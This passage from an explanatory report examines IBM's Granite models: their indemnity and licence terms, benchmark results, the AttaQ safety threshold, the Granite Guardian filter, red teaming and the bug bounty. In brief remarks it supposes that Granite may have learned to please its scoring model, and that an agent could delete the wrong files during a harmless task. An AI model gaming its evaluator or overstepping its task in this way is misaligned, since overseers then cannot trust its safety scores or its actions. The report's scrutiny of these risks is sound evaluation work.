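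In practice the two may be hard to separate. A language model does not record which documents led to a given sentence, so IBM and the customer could disagree about where a passage came from. A company that downloads Granite and fine-tunes it elsewhere avoids this dispute because it bears the risk either way.

Combinations with other software raise a similar problem. The British agreement excludes claims based on non-IBM products or on items that IBM did not provide. IBM's *PAExpress Agreement International English*, another of its base contracts, is stricter and excludes claims based "in whole or part" on such items. A patent may cover a whole process, such as retrieving documents from a database and summarising them. If the database comes from another supplier, the stricter wording could leave the customer without protection even though Granite generated the summary.

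A company can also use watsonx through another vendor's product. In Airtable's *IBM watsonx Additional Terms* (2024), the suppliers of watsonx disclaim any implied warranty of non-infringement, and the liability limits in the company's contract with Airtable apply. The company would have to look for protection in that contract.

### What the two users may do

The Orchestrate licence forbids customers to use foundation models for mass surveillance or racial profiling, to impersonate someone deceptively, to hide from people that they are dealing with AI, or to generate malware. It also bans fully automated decisions in critical processes, or where life, property or a person's legal rights are at stake. A public agency could let Granite summarise a benefit claim, but a human would have to make any decision to reject it. The same list appears in IBM's *Terms of use* for its public Granite demo.

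Apache 2.0 contains none of these bans. Criminal law, data protection law and the EU AI Act still apply to anyone who downloads the models, but IBM has no contractual right to object to a harmful but legal use. Open-source licences omit such bans deliberately, because the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of use.

For most businesses, the commercial limits probably matter more. Under the British agreement, a customer needs IBM's written agreement to resell direct access to an IBM cloud service, or to build the service into a product and market it to others under the customer's own brand. A start-up can sell an assistant based on the downloaded Granite model without asking IBM. The Orchestrate licence also forbids customers to extract the parameters of any model, although anyone can download Granite's from Hugging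 Face.

### What the promise is worth

Other large developers make similar promises. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* records that OpenAI's indemnity for business customers does not apply if they knew or should have known that an output was infringing, or if they disabled safety features. Microsoft's 2023 commitment required customers to use its content filters, and Google announced in October 2023 that it would cover claims over both its training data and its models' output. IBM's promise is more distinctive in that customers can inspect and download the model it covers, though they have to pay for access through watsonx to get the indemnity.

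The indemnity moves the cost of infringement claims from the customer to IBM. It does not show that IBM had the right to use its training data, and IBM does not guarantee this even to paying customers. In the British agreement, IBM disclaims the implied warranty of non-infringement in one section and promises to pay for infringement claims two sections later. IBM's piracy blocklist and data clearance make such claims less likely, and unlimited liability gives IBM a financial reason to take both seriously. But a company could also offer the indemnity because it expects few lawsuits against its customers. The best-known copyright cases over AI training have targeted developers, who would have to pay for their own defence with or without an indemnity.

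The indemnity also does not cover everything a customer could lose. If IBM asks a company to stop using an output, the company may have to withdraw a product or rewrite its software, and the British agreement excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well the indemnity works in practice, because IBM controls the defence and can settle a claim before it reaches a court.

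Above the Law's *From Boilerplate to Architecture* (2026) argues that a single intellectual property clause no longer suits AI contracts, and that customers should ask who bears each risk. With watsonx, IBM bears the risk of claims over training data, and the customer bears the risk of claims over its own data. The risk of claims over outputs shifts between them depending on settings such as logging. For a company that mostly summarises its own documents, claims over outputs may be a small risk, and a free download may suit it better. The indemnity is worth more to a company that generates large amounts of new text or code and could not afford to defend a lawsuit.

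## How do the small models perform, and how does IBM test their safety?

IBM itself ran most of the published tests of Granite. For the first generation, it compared granite.13b with Meta's Llama 2 and a few older open models on ten public finance benchmarks. The scores below, from *Granite Foundation Models*, are for the chat versions. They run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Task | Granite 13B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
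|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of earnings calls | 0.411 | 0.541 | 0.504 |
| Sorting news headlines about gold | 0.808 | 0.744 | 0.840 |
| Finding names in credit agreements | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.550 |
| Finding key figures in company reports | 0.504 | 0.539 | 0.679 |
| Labelling numbers in company filings | 0.765 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Ranking documents for opinion questions | 0.584 | 0.667 | 0.638 |
| Sentiment of financial news and posts | 0.795 | 0.849 | 0.859 |
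| Ranking answers on insurance | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.472 |
| Calculations over several questions | 0.407 | 0.261 | 0.304 |
| Summarising financial news | 0.416 | 0.420 | 0.427 |

Granite scored higher than the Llama model of its own size on five tasks and lower on five. It scored higher than the 70B model on three. It did best on the calculations, where it beat every other model IBM tested.

The earnings-call scores are hard to interpret. Seven of the 11 models scored exactly 0.411, probably because they gave the same answer to every question. Granite's instruct model scored highest, at 0.618, but it may have been trained on some of the test material. IBM had added a dataset of earnings calls to the training data for version 2, and the dataset's description closely matches the benchmark's. That overlap can't fully explain the score, since the chat model was built on the same base and still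 scored 0.411.

### Code models

Mishra and colleagues tested the code models on HumanEvalSynthesize, in which a model writes short functions in six programming languages and the functions are run to see if they work. The 8B Granite base model solved 43.5% of the problems on its first attempt. Google's CodeGemma 7B solved 41.5%, StarCoder2 7B 37.4% and Llama 3 8B 29.0%. Granite's lead was larger when the test also included fixing and explaining code. Across all three tasks, it averaged 33.2%, compared with CodeGemma's 21.3%.

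The Granite 20B finished 0.1 points behind the smaller StarCoder2 15B. On MultiPL-E, a similar test in 18 programming languages, CodeGemma beat the Granite 8B in 12 of them. Among the instruct models, Granite 8B averaged 49.6% to Llama 3 8B's 36.9% but scored lower in Python, and Llama 3 70B beat every Granite model.

The team used the same script for all models, but some may still have scored below their ability. Despite trying many prompts and settings, they could not get reasonable Python results from the Llama 3 70B base model, and the 25% the team recorded lowered that model's average.

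### Granite 3.0 against Llama 3.1 and Mistral

IBM also ran all the comparisons in *Granite 3.0 Language Models*. Across 23 general tasks, the 8B instruct model averaged 54.3, compared with 52.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and 45.9 for Mistral 7B. Granite beat Llama on 16 of the tasks. The last three rows below come from separate tests of business uses.

| Test | Granite 3.0 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
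|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8 | 68.3 | 62.0 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 34.5 | 38.0 | 30.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.0 | 65.0 | 37.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.9 | 34.5 | 13.1 |
| Explaining code | 57.2 | 45.9 | 21.7 |
| Fixing code | 65.9 | 68.9 | 53.1 |
| Calling software tools | 51.5 | 48.3 | 43.6 |
| Cybersecurity knowledge | 70.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 |
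| Correct answers from documents | 66.2 | 62.7 | 63.0 |

Granite's general lead over Llama is small, and about a third of it comes from explaining code. Its base model was 5.2 points ahead of Llama's on a similar set of tasks, so Meta apparently gained more from post-training.

In cybersecurity, Granite scored slightly higher than Llama on seven public tests (71.9 to 71.3) and much higher on eight that IBM had built itself (68.9 to 57.0). Granite was clearly weaker at answering technical support questions from documents, where it scored 33.9 for faithfulness to the documents, compared with 58.1 for Llama and 71.0 for Mistral. Overall, the 8B Granite and Llama models were close enough that a company would have had to test both on its own work.

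### Where Granite stands in 2026

Granite's scores have risen sharply since then. IBM reports that Granite 4.2 8B gets 74.0% on MMLU-Pro, more than twice the 3.0 model's score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it gets 64.1%, while Granite 3.0 8B got 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the gain probably comes from the newer model's ability to reason before it answers.

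Other developers' small models have improved too. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine difficult evaluations, including office work, programming and science, into an Intelligence Index. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 8B* listed the model's score as 5, half the median of 10 for comparable open models. Those models have 4 to 40 billion parameters, and many are much larger than Granite, which may explain part of the gap.

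The smallest model, the 3B, does better against its peers. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Granite 4.2 3B Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave it a 9, compared with a median of 5 for open models of up to 4 billion parameters. This score doesn't show that the 3B is better than the 8B, because the index may have changed between the two tests. The 30B, the strongest of the three in most of IBM's own tests, has no score in Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Granite 4.2 30B*, because no provider offers a public API for it.

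### Can a small model replace a large one?

IBM reported costs 3 to 23 times lower than those of frontier models, and said it believed that a small model tuned on a company's own data could rival larger ones on a specific task. This argument for Granite does not require the models to win general benchmarks.

For the tuning, IBM recommended InstructLab, a method it had introduced with Red Hat in May 2024. A company first identifies the knowledge and skills the model lacks and arranges them in a tree of topics, keeping knowledge separate from skills. For each topic, an employee writes a handful of sample questions and answers and, for knowledge, supplies a source document. A larger "teacher" model uses these to generate many more examples, and a filter removes the poor ones. The small model then trains on the rest, first on knowledge and then on skills, with some earlier material mixed in so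 that it forgets less. This saves employees from writing thousands of examples, but the small model will also learn any of the teacher's mistakes that get through the filter.

In comparing prices for its early customer trials, IBM assumed that 80% of the tokens were input and 20% output. At the time, OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, so a million tokens in this mix cost

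0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $10 = $4.00.

At IBM's list price of $0.212 per million tokens, the Granite 3 8B costs about a nineteenth of that. IBM's range is therefore plausible as a comparison of prices. It is weak evidence that the small model did the job as well, because IBM did not publish the tasks or either model's accuracy. The comparison also holds only if both models need the same number of tokens. Granite 4.2 3B used 92 million tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, while the median for its group was 67 million.

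Some outside evidence suggests that tuning can make up for a lack of size on narrow tasks. In 2024 Predibase tuned ten small open models on 31 tasks and found that they beat an untuned GPT-4 by 10 points on average. Predibase used a different method from InstructLab, and it had a commercial interest in the results because it sells fine-tuning software.

Most of the saving over a frontier model comes from using a small model, whether from IBM or another developer, and Granite is not always the cheapest. With IBM's mix of input and output and the prices listed by Artificial Analysis, Granite 4.2 8B costs about 10 cents per million tokens, compared with 18 cents at the median prices for its group. The 3B model costs about 5 cents, while the median for the smallest models is under 2 cents.

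### The release threshold

IBM told Stanford CRFM in 2025 that it would hold back any model that averaged less than 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of questions IBM compiled to provoke harmful answers. The questions fall into seven categories, including violence and the disclosure of personal information.

A preference model scores the answers. Developers train such a model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and it learns to give the better answer a higher number. For Granite 1, IBM used a preference model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. It limited the raw score *r* to between −8 and 1 and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1:

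*s* = (*r* + 8) / 9.

On this scale, 0.8 corresponds to a raw score of −0.8. The seven category scores for Granite 3.0 8B were:

| Category | Score |
|---|---|
| Explicit content | 0.85 |
| Deception | 0.87 |
| Discrimination | 0.85 |
| Harmful information | 0.86 |
| Violence | 0.86 |
| Substance abuse | 0.84 |
| Personal information | 0.81 |

They add up to 5.94, and dividing by seven gives 0.85, so the model passed.

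A fixed threshold is useful because it commits IBM to a standard outsiders can check, and IBM has published the questions. But an average can hide a serious weakness. With the other six scores unchanged, the score for personal information could have fallen to 0.47 and the model would still have passed. An average can also hide poor individual answers, since a model that scores 0.9 on nine answers out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth still averages 0.85.

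The result also depends on the system prompt, the model's standing instruction. Granite 1's chat model scored 0.837 with IBM's recommended prompt and 0.686 without it. IBM does not specify whether the threshold applies to the score with or without that prompt, and anyone who downloads a model can change the prompt.

By Granite 3.0, IBM had switched to a preference model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, so scores from different generations may not be comparable. This preference model was trained partly on Anthropic's data, which also made up 30% of the data for Granite 3.0's reinforcement learning. Granite may have become safer in general, or it may partly have learned to produce responses that this kind of preference model scores highly.

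IBM also ran two tests with other judges, and the results suggest that the improvement was real. On SALAD-Bench, a collection of about 21,000 safety questions, 95.3% of Granite 3.0 8B's answers were safe, compared with 90.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. On ALERT, a similar test, both models scored about 99%.

### What AttaQ leaves out

None of the seven categories separately measures whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, or whether it could act on its own in dangerous ways. Some of the questions on harmful information may touch on these subjects, but the judge rates how harmless an answer seems, not how much it would help an attacker. IBM's cybersecurity tests don't measure these risks either, since they test knowledge mainly useful to defenders, such as how to classify a threat.

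The main defence of this approach is that models of this size pose less of that risk. Granite 3.0 8B answered only a third of the GPQA questions correctly, so it was unlikely to help an expert much with a weapon. A malicious user could also download a stronger open model from another developer, so withholding Granite would achieve little.

This argument was strong in 2024 but has weakened since. In IBM's tests, Granite 4.2 8B fixed 47.7% of the real software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the 30B fixed 57%. A model that scores below the median for small models can still be harmful if the whole group is improving. Since IBM cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, it would make sense for IBM to measure dangerous capabilities before release, even if it expects low scores.

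### Granite Guardian

By default, Granite Guardian checks prompts and answers for harm in general, but a developer can select a specific risk or write a new definition, as a guide on Hugging Face explains. The options fall into three groups:

- **Harmful content:** violence, sexual content, profanity, social bias and unethical behaviour, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.
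- **Answers based on documents:** whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question, whether the answer is supported by that text, and whether it addresses what the user asked.
- **Software tools:** whether the model has made up a function or its inputs.

The second group matters for many ordinary business uses. If a customer asks about a refund and the chatbot invents a deadline, Guardian can flag the answer because the company's policy does not support it, even though the answer contains nothing offensive.

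IBM made Guardian by fine-tuning Granite language models on human-labelled and synthetic examples. In IBM's 2024 paper on Guardian, the 8B version had an AUC of 0.871 for harmful content and 0.854 for unsupported answers. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At launch, IBM reported that Guardian was more accurate on average than all three generations of Meta's Llama Guard.

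In 2025, Granite Guardian models also held six of the top ten places on GuardBench, an outside leaderboard of safety filters based on 40 datasets that researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected.

Guardian still makes many mistakes. IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports a balanced accuracy of 0.76 for the current version on unsupported answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on supported answers and its accuracy on unsupported ones, so its error rate across the two groups averages about one in four. Its score for detecting fabricated tool calls rose from 0.74 to 0.79, but IBM describes its general safety results only as competitive with earlier versions.

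IBM recommends using Guardian, and developers on watsonx can turn it on with a setting, but anyone who downloads Granite can run it without that protection. A practical reason to do so is that running an 8B Guardian alongside an 8B Granite roughly doubles the memory needed, and each check adds a delay.

### Outside scrutiny

IBM has paid two companies for red teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Robust Intelligence, owned by Cisco, supplied an automated tool, and HiddenLayer tested the Granite vision model by hand. IBM told Stanford CRFM that it had no control over the results, but the companies report them directly to IBM, which has not disclosed what they found.

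The other main channel is a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for finding flaws. IBM's older reporting scheme accepted reports of harmful answers from its products but paid nothing and excluded deliberate attacks. IBM hired HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to set one up for Granite, with up to $100,000 in rewards in the first year. IBM planned to start the programme with the release of Granite 4.0. No figures on successful attacks or payments seem to be public, so it is hard to tell what the programme has achieved.

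Under the initial rules, researchers had to get a harmful answer past Granite Guardian. This is a sensible test of the system IBM recommends, but it is less informative about Granite alone, which many people download.

As of its 2025 answers, IBM did not work with any government body or AI safety institute to evaluate Granite after release. Independent studies of Granite's safety are also scarce, perhaps because researchers focus on more capable or more popular models. Most of the evidence on how Granite itself responds to harmful requests therefore comes from IBM.

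### Does the threshold still apply to Granite 4?

IBM said the threshold applied to "any model release", and its model cards for Granite 4.0 still listed AttaQ scores, all above 0.8. *Granite 4.2*, IBM's documentation for its newest language models, gives no safety scores and mentions neither AttaQ nor Granite Guardian. It does mention ISO certification and cryptographic signatures, which let users verify that a downloaded file comes from IBM. IBM may still apply the threshold internally, but a customer would have to ask for the score or run the public AttaQ questions themselves.

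Granite 4.2 would also be harder to assess with AttaQ than the 2024 models were. It reasons at length before answering and can use software tools to carry out tasks, while AttaQ was designed to judge answers to questions. A model could refuse every harmful question in AttaQ and still delete the wrong files while working on a harmless request.
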